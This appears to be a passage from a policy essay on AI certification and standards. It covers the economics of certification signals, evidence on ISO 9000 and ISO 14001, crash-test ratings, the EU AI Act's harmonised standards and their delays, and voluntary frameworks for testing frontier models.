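Suppose certification costs a trustworthy firm $40,000 and an untrustworthy one $120,000, and either would gain $80,000 in extra business if every buyer asked for the certificate. The trustworthy firm certifies because it comes out $40,000 ahead, while the untrustworthy firm doesn't because it would lose $40,000. A buyer can then infer whether a firm is trustworthy from whether it has the certificate, without understanding anything about the audit.

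If only some buyers ask, the gain shrinks in proportion. Here is each firm's net result, in US dollars:

| Share of buyers who ask | Gain from certifying | Trustworthy firm (cost 40,000) | Untrustworthy firm (cost 120,000) | Untrustworthy firm that games the audit (cost 60,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80,000 | +40,000 | −40,000 | +20,000 |
| 75% | 60,000 | +20,000 | −60,000 | 0 |
| 60% | 48,000 | +8,000 | −72,000 | −12,000 |
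| 40% | 32,000 | −8,000 | −88,000 | −28,000 |

The trustworthy firm breaks even on certification when half the buyers ask for a certificate. Below that share, no firm gets certified, so the buyers who do ask find no certified vendor and may well stop asking. A useful certificate, like a good file format, can therefore fail to take off because too few others already use it.

The last column shows what happens if the untrustworthy firm finds a cheaper way to get certified, perhaps by buying ready-made documents from a consultant or tuning its system to the test. If certification costs it $60,000, it gains $20,000 when every buyer asks for a certificate. Both firms then certify, and the certificate no longer distinguishes them. When between half and three-quarters of buyers ask, the certificate still distinguishes them, because faking isn't yet worth the money. A certificate that works can therefore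 fail as more buyers ask for it, unless whoever revises the standard makes faking more expensive.

In general, the certificate separates the two kinds of firm when

$$c_T < qG < c_U$$

where $c_T$ and $c_U$ are the costs to the trustworthy and the untrustworthy firm, $G$ is the gain when every buyer asks, and $q$ is the share of buyers who do.

Buyers who realise that bad firms also hold the certificate may stop paying extra for it. If they keep asking for it because the question is on a standard purchasing form, the two firms in the example will continue to spend a combined $100,000 on a certificate that doesn't help buyers distinguish good firms from bad ones.

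Even a signal that perfectly separates trustworthy firms from untrustworthy ones may not improve any of them, since the trustworthy firms were trustworthy before they certified. Whether the certificate also changes behaviour depends on what the untrustworthy firm's $120,000 would pay for. If it would pay for real reform, a gain of more than $120,000 would persuade the firm to reform, and everyone would be better off. But if the firm could buy a fake for $60,000, it would do that instead.

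### Pressure from customers and governments

ISO 9000, a family of quality-management standards, is a good case for testing which of these forces makes a certificate spread. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it certifies an organisation's processes, not its products. Certification was expensive, averaging about $187,000 per firm in 1996, and researchers disagreed about whether it improved anything. Yet the number of certificates rose from 27,000 in 48 countries in 1993 to more than 400,000 in 158 countries and territories by the end of 1999.

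Guler, Guillén and Macpherson (2002), in *Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices*, analysed the number of certificates in 85 countries from 1993 to 1998. They compared each country with itself over time, which removes the effect of any fixed national difference, and controlled for the size of its workforce and its income per head. They then tested several possible causes:

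- the size of government spending, as a rough measure of the state's power as a customer;
- foreign investment in the country, as a measure of the presence of multinational companies;
- technical publications on quality and engineering, as a measure of expert knowledge;
- trade with countries that already had many certificates;
- competition with such countries, measured by how similar their exports and imports were.

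For trade, the researchers weighted each partner's certificates by the square of its share in the country's trade:

$$\text{Exposure}_i=\sum_j \text{ISO}_j\left(\frac{\text{Trade}_{ij}}{\text{Trade}_i}\right)^2$$

A partner with 10,000 certificates adds 2,500 to a country's exposure if it accounts for half of that country's trade, but only 100 if it accounts for a tenth. The measure captures dependence on a few large customers.

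This exposure had the largest effect. If the coefficients are read roughly as percentages, a 10% increase in it was associated with about 7% more certificates, compared with 4–5% for the same increase in government spending, 4% for foreign investment and 1% for competition. Technical publications had no significant effect in the main model, though one would most expect an effect there if firms had adopted ISO 9000 mainly because engineers had learned that it worked.

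These results support the pressure explanation but don't prove it. Total government spending includes health and education, so it is only a rough measure of spending on contracts. Its effect lost significance under a simpler statistical method, and technical publications became significant under two other methods. The history is easier to interpret. The first push for the standard came from energy, defence and telecommunications equipment, where the state is often the customer. European directives then called for registered quality systems in some cases, and in the mid-1990s the US Department of Defense, NASA and other federal agencies decided to accept ISO certification for their suppliers.

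Private customers can have the same effect, even on suppliers abroad. *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains* tests the account that European firms certified first and then required their foreign suppliers to do so. In this account, the standard then spread to other firms in the suppliers' countries, including some that did not export to Europe. Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe a similar path for SOC 2, an auditing standard for how service companies protect customer data. No law required SOC 2, but it became effectively compulsory for suppliers when large corporate buyers began to demand independent evidence of security. Papakonstantinou and colleagues hope that AI certification will spread in the same way.

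Large customers can't always make their suppliers adopt a standard. Ford and other carmakers required suppliers to certify to ISO 14001, and the industry's biggest customers wanted this done by 2003. By July of that year, only 25% of automotive suppliers in North America had adopted the standard. Buyers are less able to enforce a requirement when they would find it hard to replace the three-quarters of their suppliers that haven't met it.

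Firms describe their own motives more favourably. A 2025 survey by IFAN, a federation of standards users, received 861 responses and found that quality and safety were the main reasons for adopting standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025*. Respondents also cited regulation and suppliers' requirements. The survey covers standards of every kind, including technical ones that directly improve a product, so its results need not conflict with the ISO 9000 study. But respondents to such surveys rarely say that they adopted a standard because a customer required it.

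Pressure to adopt a standard also changes who governs it. An ISO committee of experts wrote ISO 9000, but states and large companies decided whether suppliers needed it. A big customer that can demand a certificate can also choose which one, and so can decide which of several competing standards survives.

### Whether certified firms behave differently

Environmental management is a better test than quality management of whether adopting a standard changes behaviour, because regulators keep independent records of pollution and violations. ISO 14001, like ISO/IEC 42001, is a management-system standard, so a factory with a poor legal record can still be certified if it commits to improving and sets up the required system.

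The best-known positive findings come from two studies of American facilities subject to clean-air law. *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) compared more than 3,000 facilities and found that certified ones reduced their pollution emissions more than uncertified ones. The "weak swords" are the standard's limited monitoring and sanctions.

Their other study, *Green Clubs*, covers compliance with the law at 3,709 facilities, 151 of which had certified by the end of 2001. Facilities choose whether to certify, and those that do may have been improving anyway, so simply comparing certified and uncertified facilities would be misleading. Potoski and Prakash first estimated each facility's chance of certifying from its record, emissions, size, inspections and location, then estimated the effect of certification on compliance, correcting for facilities' choice to certify.

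They concluded that certification cut the time a facility spent in violation by about 7% of the year, or 25 days. The standard error implies a 95% range from roughly four days to 52. In the simple averages, the difference was only about four days a year, with certified facilities in violation 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%. Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the statistical adjustment, and there is little evidence of a benefit without it. Adjusting is reasonable because facilities with middling records were the most likely to certify and had more room to improve.

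*The effect of ISO 14001 on environmental performance* (Arimura, Darnall and colleagues, 2016) finds that the standard's effect on pollution varies between countries and between kinds of environmental impact, and that the usual corrections for self-selection may not be enough.

Results elsewhere are mixed. In data on more than 80,000 Mexican facilities, plants that regulators had recently fined were more likely than others to certify. Regulators went on to fine the certified plants just as often as similar uncertified ones. *The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance* followed Swedish manufacturers for 12 years, 66 with an environmental management system and 50 without. In at least some of the six environmental areas it covered, certified firms did not differ significantly from the rest. But a simple comparison of so few firms would reliably detect only a large difference,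 of about half a standard deviation, so the result doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

An average can also hide a benefit at one end of the range. *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance* (Nemati, Zheng and Hu, 2016) separated American makers of transport equipment by how much toxic material they released, and found a significant reduction among the 10% that released the most. This is consistent with *Green Clubs*, which estimated a somewhat smaller effect among facilities with perfect past records.

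Much of the disagreement could come from differences in what firms do after certification. Some obtain the certificate for their reputation and carry on much as before, which researchers call decoupling. Ferrón Vílchez (2016) uses the term "low implementers" for firms that put very little time or money into the certified system. When researchers have measured how thoroughly facilities implemented ISO 14001, the thorough ones had better environmental performance than uncertified facilities. The low implementers did not differ significantly from uncertified facilities, and neither did certified facilities as a whole.

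This is the same problem as the $60,000 fake in the certification example. A buyer would need to know how well each facility had implemented the standard, which is what the certificate was supposed to show.

ISO 14001 probably improves some facilities, mostly ones with room to improve and managers who take it seriously, but its average effect is small or uncertain. Potoski and Prakash suggest that outside audits help by making it harder for members to shirk. They contrast ISO 14001 with Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's own programme, which did not appear to reduce its members' emissions. They decline to claim that ISO 14001 would work with weaker law behind it. The certified factories they studied already faced inspectors who could fine them, while most firms that certify to ISO/IEC 42001 face no enforcement as well established.

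Nobody could yet repeat these studies for AI. The American ones depended on government databases that record each facility's emissions and violations whether or not it is certified. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that the United States has no standardised, compulsory channel for reporting AI failures. Without one, researchers can count AI certificates but can't compare how often certified and uncertified firms' systems fail.

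### Ratings that don't need the maker's consent

Car crash tests don't depend on carmakers choosing to be certified. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American organisation funded by car insurers, crashes cars and publishes the ratings. A maker can't hide an unsafe car by opting out, so buyers don't have to guess what a missing rating means. The tests also measure the car itself, so a maker can't improve its rating by keeping better records.

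Carmakers change their designs in response to these tests, but sometimes they improve only the part of the car being tested. In 2012 the institute introduced a test in which only a quarter of the car's front end, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier. Many makers changed the structure of their cars, and ratings rose. In 2016 the institute ran the same crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings on the driver's side. Only one would have earned a good rating on the passenger side. Some makers had strengthened only the side that the institute tested. The institute began rating the passenger side in 2017.

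Drivers were still safer than before, but the improvement was limited to what the test covered. Drivers of cars with good ratings in an older frontal test have also died less often in real frontal crashes than drivers of cars with poor ratings, although careful drivers may be more likely to choose safe cars. An outcome test seems to change products more reliably than a management certificate does, but the changes follow whatever the test measures. The institute could close the gap because it could revise its test without carmakers' agreement.

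AI researchers can do something similar with models that are open to the public, and they already run benchmarks without asking the developer. Testing a system in use is harder. An outsider could talk to the electricity company's chatbot, but testing whether it discloses customers' data would require dummy accounts in the company's records, which only the company can create.

### Uptake of AI certification

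Few organisations are certified to ISO/IEC 42001 so far. In August 2026 Omkar Joshi, who runs BSI's AI and digital business worldwide, put the global number of certificates at 500 to 600, compared with more than 100,000 for security standards such as ISO/IEC 27001. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported his figures in *信任的锚点* (2026). BSI helped draft ISO/IEC 42001 and sells certification to it, so it gains if firms come to see the certificate as the next one to get, but a low count does little to promote it. GlobalSTD's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013&2022 Information Security Management Systems 2024 Certificate Statistics* (2025) reproduces an official total of 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001, which is close to Joshi's figure for security standards.

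The ISO Survey is the official annual count of management-system certificates. It covers ISO/IEC 42001 only from the 2025 edition, so it can't yet show a trend. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) reports more than 3.28 million valid certificates at the end of 2025 across all the standards it covers, including 1,611,729 for ISO 9001, the main standard in the ISO 9000 family, and 739,390 for ISO 14001. Six hundred certificates would be less than 0.02% of the total. The survey counts only certificates from accredited certifiers, so it misses any from unaccredited ones.

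New standards often start slowly, and ISO/IEC 42001 was less than three years old when Joshi gave his estimate. ISO 14001 came out in 1996 and had more than 36,000 certified facilities by 2001. ISO/IEC 42001 certifications would have to grow sixtyfold between August 2026 and December 2028, or nearly sixfold a year, to match that figure five years after the standard's publication. Such growth is possible from a small base, but it would need much stronger demand than there has been so far.

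Joshi told Yicai that technology companies at the top of supply chains now often require suppliers bidding for large projects to meet such standards, and that small firms see this as an opportunity. If so, AI certification is spreading as ISO 9000 did, because customers demand it. He also cited a BSI survey in which more than 60% of companies planned to strengthen their AI governance but only a quarter had a formal programme. Companies without one would find certification expensive, because they would have to build the management system before anyone could audit it.

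The number of certified firms may be low because too few buyers ask for certification, which would leave most firms below the break-even point in the certification example. Or firms may have been waiting for accredited certifiers, since UKAS approved its first only in November 2025. If firms were waiting, the number should rise quickly now that accreditors in several countries have begun to approve certifiers. But if too few buyers are asking, more certifiers will make little difference until large customers, insurers or governments start to insist on certification.

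## Standards given legal force by regulation

A government doesn't have to wait for buyers to start asking for a certificate. It can pass a law about how AI systems must perform and recognise a standard as one way to comply. The argument that this will lead firms to adopt a standard has four steps:

- The law creates a duty, for example to make a system accurate enough for its purpose.
- The duty is too vague for a firm to know whether it has complied.
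- Following the recognised standard is the cheapest safe way to comply.
- So firms adopt the standard, including firms that no customer would have persuaded.

The EU's AI Act, published in 2024, is the main test of this argument. Many of its duties fall on providers of "high-risk" systems, meaning firms that sell these systems or put them into service under their own name. High-risk systems include safety components of regulated products and systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring, education and law enforcement. A tool that ranks job applicants would count as high-risk, but the electricity company's chatbot probably would not, because it only answers customers' questions.

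The first two steps work well for a tool like that. Article 15 of the Act requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy. A vendor whose tool ranks applicants correctly 90% of the time can't tell from those words whether 90% is enough, or how to measure accuracy.

The third step depends on how likely a regulator is to reject a firm's own approach. Suppose following the standard costs a vendor €200,000, and regulators never reject a firm that follows it. Documenting its own method would cost the vendor €120,000, but if a regulator rejected that method, redesign and lost sales would cost another €2 million. With a 10% chance of rejection, the vendor's own method costs €320,000 on average, so the standard is cheaper. With a 2% chance, it costs €160,000, and the vendor ignores the standard. The two options cost the same at 4%.

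The vendor could also decide not to comply at all. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust as Monitoring*, model this choice as a repeated game between AI developers and users, in which both sides gradually copy whatever pays best. A developer earns $b$ each time someone uses its system. It either pays $c$ to make the system safe or risks a penalty $v$ for leaving it unsafe. Against users who never check, safety pays only if

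$$b-c>b-v,\quad\text{that is, } v>c$$

Users who check every result and leave after a bad one are harder to exploit. An unsafe developer earns from them only once in $r$ rounds, an average of $(b-v)/r$ per round. With $b=100$, $c=20$, $v=10$ and $r=10$, a safe developer earns 80 per round, while an unsafe one earns 90 from trusting users but only 9 from users who check. However, checking takes time or money, so once most systems are safe, users who stop checking do better, and unsafe development becomes profitable again. In the model, safe and widely used systems last when the penalty exceeds the cost of safety and checking takes little enough time or money that users can still do it occasionally.

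This is theory without data, and the model's penalty, $v$, is a fixed number. In practice, $v$ is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If a regulator catches one unsafe developer in 20, deterrence requires a fine more than 20 times what a developer saves by being unsafe. A legal standard could help by making compliance cheaper and by giving users an easy way to check a system, but users get that check only if the standard measures the system itself.

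### From a request to a presumption of conformity

A standard gains legal force under the AI Act in five stages, most of which the European Commission, the EU's executive, describes in its guidance:

1. **Request.** The Commission asks the European standards organisations for a standard and specifies which legal requirements it should cover. For high-risk AI it asked CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN.
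2. **Drafting.** Experts from industry, civil society and academia write the text in JTC 21, the AI committee that CEN and CENELEC share. Commission officials attend meetings but don't draft.
3. **Enquiry and vote.** The national bodies collect comments and vote on the draft. A formal vote on the final text normally follows.
4. **Review.** The Commission checks the published standard against the Act.
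5. **Citation.** If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. An annex to the standard shows which clauses correspond to which legal requirements.

Citation turns the text into a harmonised standard and brings the *presumption of conformity*. A provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, but no others, and an authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise. A provider may use another method, but must then show that the method is good enough.

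Article 41 of the Act also lets the Commission write *common specifications* itself if the standards organisations refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver a text that falls short, for instance on fundamental rights. Following these specifications brings the same presumption. This power gives the Commission some leverage over JTC 21, but the leverage is limited because the Commission would probably need many of the same experts to write its own text.

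### The record since 2023

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was published, so the experts spent that time writing standards for an unfinished law. CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline, April 2025, and the Commission then issued an updated request. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the Parliament's research service, gives the new deadline as August 2025, while a presentation from the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, gives it as August 2026. By either date, most of the work was unfinished. The Council's presentation attributes the delay partly to the standards being technically complex and the first of their kind.

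On 30 September 2025, the technical board of CEN and CENELEC stopped registering new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). In October, the board took further emergency measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* announced that a small drafting group would finish six of the most delayed drafts. It also allowed a draft that passed its enquiry to skip the formal vote, in which case any comments from the enquiry would have to wait for the next version.

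The quality-management standard, EN 18286, was the first to reach an enquiry after that decision, and it failed. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft had too little support from national members, both by number of votes and when votes were weighted by population. The enquiry produced 1,288 comments. JTC 21 scheduled five days of meetings in London in March to resolve the remaining disputes, and the revised text went to a formal vote after all, passing in June.

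Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for AI used in hiring, education and similar areas from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for high-risk AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. One reason the regulation gives is that the standards were late.

In effect, EU lawmakers accepted that the duties were too vague to enforce without standards, as the second step of the argument assumes. This also unintentionally gave the standards organisations the power to delay the law, and by finishing late they helped to delay it by 16 months.

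Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records that EN 18286 became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. That was 41 months after the original request.

### What EN 18286 covers

EN 18286 is a management-system standard that sets out how a provider of AI systems should define, run and maintain the quality management required by Article 17 of the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as applying to every sector and as part of a wider suite of standards. A vendor that follows it is presumed to have adequate quality management, but this presumption does not cover whether its hiring tool is accurate or fair.

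The Commission asked for this new standard because the goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001 differ too much from those of the Act's quality-management duty. CEN and CENELEC have considered adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, but they don't intend it to be harmonised under the Act, so an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not give a presumption of conformity.

Sellers of standards can blur these distinctions. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) advertised EN 18286 in July as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". The presumption began only with the citation in October, and it covers only one part of the Act.

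### The standards that would measure systems

The Commission's request covers ten areas, including quality management. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed the documents for most of the other nine as still in development. National and European catalogues, including DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), have more recent entries. The letters "pr" before a number mark a draft.

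| Subject | Document | Latest recorded stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Citation in October 2026 | Digital Policy Alert |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft of May 2026 | CEN |
| Data quality | prEN 18284 | In development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | German edition of the draft, November 2026 | DIN |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry from May 2026 | CEN |
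| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | German edition of the draft, January 2027 | DIN |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | German enquiry until 7 October 2026 | DIN |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | German project opened August 2026, no draft listed | DIN |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | German project opened August 2026, no draft listed | DIN |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Enquiry from May 2026 | CEN |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité |

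The standards that deal most directly with measuring a system are the furthest behind. At the start of 2026, the prEN 18229 series on trustworthiness had two parts, the second of which covered accuracy and robustness. The working group had a final version almost ready for the Commission. JTC 21 has since divided the series into five parts, and accuracy and robustness are now separate projects at the end of the list. The earlier draft should save some time, but both projects must still go through most of the stages that took EN 18286 about a year.

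The logging part of the series has reached an enquiry draft, which shows the kind of requirements the series contains. The draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, requires a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. These events can include changes in its prediction accuracy or security status. The logs should let an authority reconstruct how the system was working and check that it stayed within its intended purpose.

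The provider decides how much traceability is appropriate, but the draft limits this choice. If a possible harm is irreversible, for example, the provider must keep the logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and trace its source. Systems that recognise people's faces from a distance have extra requirements covering the period of use, the reference database, the input data and the people who reviewed the results.

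This would help people measure how well a system works, although none of it measures that directly. For example, an investigator who wants to know how often a hiring tool failed last year needs last year's logs. The same catalogue lists May 2027 as the publication date.

The accuracy part will contain "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance", according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, and it is not specific to any sector. A single pass mark is therefore unlikely, and the standard will probably tell providers how to choose a metric and justify a target instead. If so, providers will still largely decide what is good enough, as they do under ISO/IEC 42001. A separate draft, ISO/IEC 23282, covers metrics and test methods for systems that process language and gives guidance on choosing among them.

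The bias standard, prEN 18283, comes closer to measurement. It sets out measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias in data and in the design of an algorithm. Its scope includes bias that the provider and the deployer (the organisation using the system) did not want, judged by their own specification and "in the context of the AI Act". Depending on the detailed requirements, a vendor that wrote a narrow specification might be able to argue that some unequal results fell outside it.

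### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. The duties have applied since August 2025 and became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). By October the Commission had not asked anyone to write harmonised standards for these duties.

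A voluntary code of practice fills the gap. The Commission has endorsed it and presents it as a practical tool comparable to a harmonised standard. Providers can use the code to show that they comply, but only a harmonised standard gives them a presumption of conformity. A firm that follows the code therefore has less legal protection than a hiring-tool vendor would get from a full set of harmonised standards.

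Much of the code concerns how firms organise themselves. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines Commitment 8, which covers who inside a firm manages systemic risk (large-scale risk from the most capable models). The firm must allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. It must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture".

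The Act's duty was too vague to follow. The code made it more specific, but these provisions still need interpretation, which the report provides. It examines the wording, the surrounding law and the purpose of each measure, compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with recommendations and a checklist. The checklist covers responsibilities and does not provide test results. Other parts of the code do call for tests of the models, but the firm sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable.

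### A voluntary framework in the United States

The US federal government, by contrast, has chosen a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, the most capable ones. The White House finalised it in August 2026 but, CBS News reported, had not published the text by 10 September. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The administration still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

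The reasons for keeping test questions and dangerous details secret don't obviously extend to the framework's whole text. Buyers who can't read it don't know which properties it covers or what a good result would mean, and developers outside the arrangement can't run the same tests for comparison. The framework may still help officials find dangerous capabilities, but while it stays secret it can't become a measurement standard for anyone else. American policy is more open elsewhere, since NIST publishes its draft test methods for comment.

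A voluntary framework also creates no legal duty, which is the first step of the argument for regulation. Developers may take part to stay on good terms with the government or to head off stricter rules, but these incentives can disappear when an administration changes its policy.

The European process also restricts access. JTC 21's working drafts are confidential until the enquiry, and even then readers usually have to pay for them. The human-oversight draft costs at least €105.20 in Germany, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). But anyone in a CEN-CENELEC member country can comment during an enquiry, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains. One draft received nearly 1,300 comments.

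### Whether European standards spread abroad

Supporters of the European approach hope its standards will shape AI elsewhere, and standards bodies outside the EU already adopt their text. CEN and CENELEC have members in 34 countries, seven of them outside the EU (Iceland, North Macedonia, Norway, Serbia, Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom). Under CEN's rules, members must adopt an approved European standard as a national standard without changing it. BSI has therefore published EN 18286 in Britain as BS EN 18286. Serbia's standards body, ISS, has been processing an early version of the accuracy and robustness draft, listed in its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025).

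This is weaker evidence than it looks. The seven countries adopt the text because they belong to CEN, whatever they think of the AI Act. National standards are also usually voluntary. A British vendor that sells only in Britain has no duty under the Act, so BS EN 18286 gives it no legal benefit.

Trade could spread the standards beyond Europe. A vendor in Canada that sells hiring software in Germany will have to meet the Act's requirements there. It might use the same quality system for all its customers, because running two would cost more. ISO 9000 probably spread partly through trade of this kind, as Guler, Guillén and Macpherson found. Limits on a product's behaviour may spread less easily than management processes. If the vendor had to remove a popular feature to pass an accuracy test, it could keep the feature in the version it sold outside Europe.

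International standards also shape European ones. The Commission prefers to build on international standards where they fit the law, and agreements with ISO let CEN adopt ISO standards in full. The draft European logging standard refers to ISO/IEC 24970, a logging standard that European and international committees developed in parallel under ISO/IEC leadership. Some of what other countries would adopt from Europe is therefore already in international standards.

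The main duties on high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, so nobody can yet observe whether they change what firms do outside Europe. The standards are known to spread among CEN's members, but their wider spread is still a prediction, and it is more plausible for EN 18286 than for any future accuracy threshold.

### The objection that standards arrive late

JTC 21's record supports this objection. The committee has delivered only one harmonised standard out of a whole suite, which has delayed the law. Work on accuracy and robustness can no longer meet the target of finishing by the end of 2026, and most of the other drafts probably cannot either.

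The new legal deadline may be tight as well. EN 18286 took about a year from the launch of its enquiry to its citation, including the failed vote. If the accuracy standard took as long, its enquiry would have to start around now for it to be cited before 2 December 2027. The process could be faster if the draft passed its enquiry at the first attempt.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a wider reform of European standard-setting. It estimates that the changes would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) lists the main measures on speed:

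- clearer deadlines for standards that the Commission requests;
- clearer rules on when the Commission can fall back on common specifications;
- more use of technical specifications from outside the European system, under set conditions;
- interim documents that firms could use to support conformity before the full standard is ready.

Six years from May 2023 would be May 2029, after all the AI Act's duties have begun. Four years would be May 2027, about six months before the main group of duties applies. The reform would therefore make a real difference to a law like this one, but it comes too late to do much for the current AI standards because the European Parliament and the Council still have to agree to it.

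The interim documents look like the most useful of these measures for AI. A test method can go out of date within a year or two, so a provisional method that experts revise often may be more useful than a polished one that takes four years. How quickly methods go out of date is also the best defence of the delay so far, because an accuracy standard finished by April 2025 would have come before most experience with AI agents, and JTC 21 would probably be rewriting it now.

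Using a small drafting group to save time also gives fewer people a say in the text, and skipping the formal vote would have let JTC 21 publish standards with faults that commenters had already pointed out. EN 18286 is reassuring because the national bodies rejected the draft and JTC 21 revised it in about five of the 41 months spent on the standard. Cutting back on consultation would not have saved much time.

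### The objection that standards decide questions of rights

Another objection is that elected lawmakers wrote "appropriate level" into the Act, but a committee of experts is now deciding what it means in practice. This matters little for log formats but a good deal for bias, because the choice of measure can determine whether a tool counts as fair.

Suppose a hiring tool assesses 100 applicants from each of two groups. By the employer's criteria, 50 people in the first group and 30 in the second are qualified, and the tool selects exactly those 80. It treats the groups equally in that every qualified applicant succeeds, but it favours the first group in the share of all applicants it selects, by 50% to 30%. To select 40 from each group, it would have to reject ten qualified people and accept ten unqualified ones. Someone could also argue that the employer's criteria are themselves unfair.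 Engineers can calculate these figures, but deciding which of them should matter in law is not an engineering question.

The risk-management draft raises a similar problem. It covers risks to fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and includes methods for deciding whether a provider's measures achieve "an acceptable level of risk". Engineers routinely set acceptable failure rates for brakes, but it is less clear that a provider should set an acceptable rate of discrimination.

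The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body that includes employers and trade unions, insists in *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* that standards remain technical tools and must not regulate workers' rights or working conditions. This position is hard to apply to a hiring tool, since any requirement about bias affects who gets a job. The Committee also calls for an assessment of each standardisation request before the Commission issues it.

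Defenders of the system point out that the Commission reviews each standard against the Act and can refuse to cite it. They add that an authority can rebut the presumption of conformity, and that the presumption applies only to the AI Act, so a rejected applicant can still sue under equality law. Consumer groups also take part in drafting. ANEC, which represents European consumers in standard-setting, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. The October proposals would strengthen the duty to include civil society and small firms, and would give the public free access to standards developed under EU law.

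These replies work better for some standards than for others. Wider participation makes an expert committee less likely to overlook a problem, but it doesn't give the committee a mandate to decide how much inequality is tolerable. The Commission could supply some of that authority through its review if it examined the choice of measures openly and gave its reasons.

Without a standard, each vendor would choose its own measure of bias, probably one on which it did well, and regulators and courts would correct the worst choices years later. A committee that works through public enquiries is preferable. It would be better still if the experts writing the standard specified several measures of unequal treatment and required providers to report all of them, while politically accountable bodies, either lawmakers or the Commission, set any limits on how much to allow.

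### Who holds the five powers

JTC 21 drafts the standards for high-risk AI, and the national standards bodies approve them. The Commission decides which subjects to request standards on and whether to cite the finished standards. Where a standard lets the provider choose a metric or target, the provider holds part of the power to set the standard.

**Revising.** JTC 21 also writes new versions of the standards, and a new version carries the presumption of conformity only after the Commission cites it. The Commission can ask for changes, but it has had little success in speeding up the committee, as the missed deadlines show.

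Providers of hiring tools and most other stand-alone high-risk systems will assess their own systems. Some other providers must hire an outside body that a national authority has approved, and can usually choose which body.

EU lawmakers set the penalties and decided when the duties begin. National authorities enforce the rules on high-risk systems, while the Commission enforces those on general-purpose models.

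**Hearing complaints.** People can complain to a national authority about a system that they think breaks the Act. A member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a harmonised standard, and the Commission then decides whether to restrict or withdraw the standard's citation. Complaints about the Commission itself can go to the European Ombudsman, who asked it in November to make the drafting of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

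## Measures controlled by large AI firms

AI developers can't wait for JTC 21 to finish its standards, because every few months they have to decide whether a new model is fit to release. They have built their own tests to help them decide. If buyers and regulators come to rely on those tests, the developers will have set the standard without any law requiring it.

Large firms can control a measure in three ways:

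- One firm's measure becomes a de facto standard, because others copy it or depend on the firm's products.
- Several firms agree on a measure in an industry consortium.
- Firms supply most of the experts on a formal committee such as JTC 21, which then publishes the measure under its own name.

### One firm's measure

A developer's main advantage is access to its model before release. It can test the model for months, while outsiders can test it early only with the developer's permission. The developer also sets the terms, such as which version outsiders see and what they may publish. The first figures about a new model therefore usually come from its developer, and anyone who later gets different figures has to explain the difference.

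Access to officials can be unequal too. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House finalised the framework in August 2026 without disclosing the metrics. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the major AI companies met officials that week, while smaller laboratories complained about the secrecy. A laboratory can't prepare for the test without knowing how officials will test its model.

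Cost also favours developers. Distinguishing a failure rate of 0.2% from one of 0.3% takes about 39,000 tests of each system. If each test of an AI agent costs $2 in computing, comparing two systems costs $156,000, excluding the cost of the test questions. A developer with its own data centres pays less per test and needs the results anyway. A university group would have to raise the money again for every new model.

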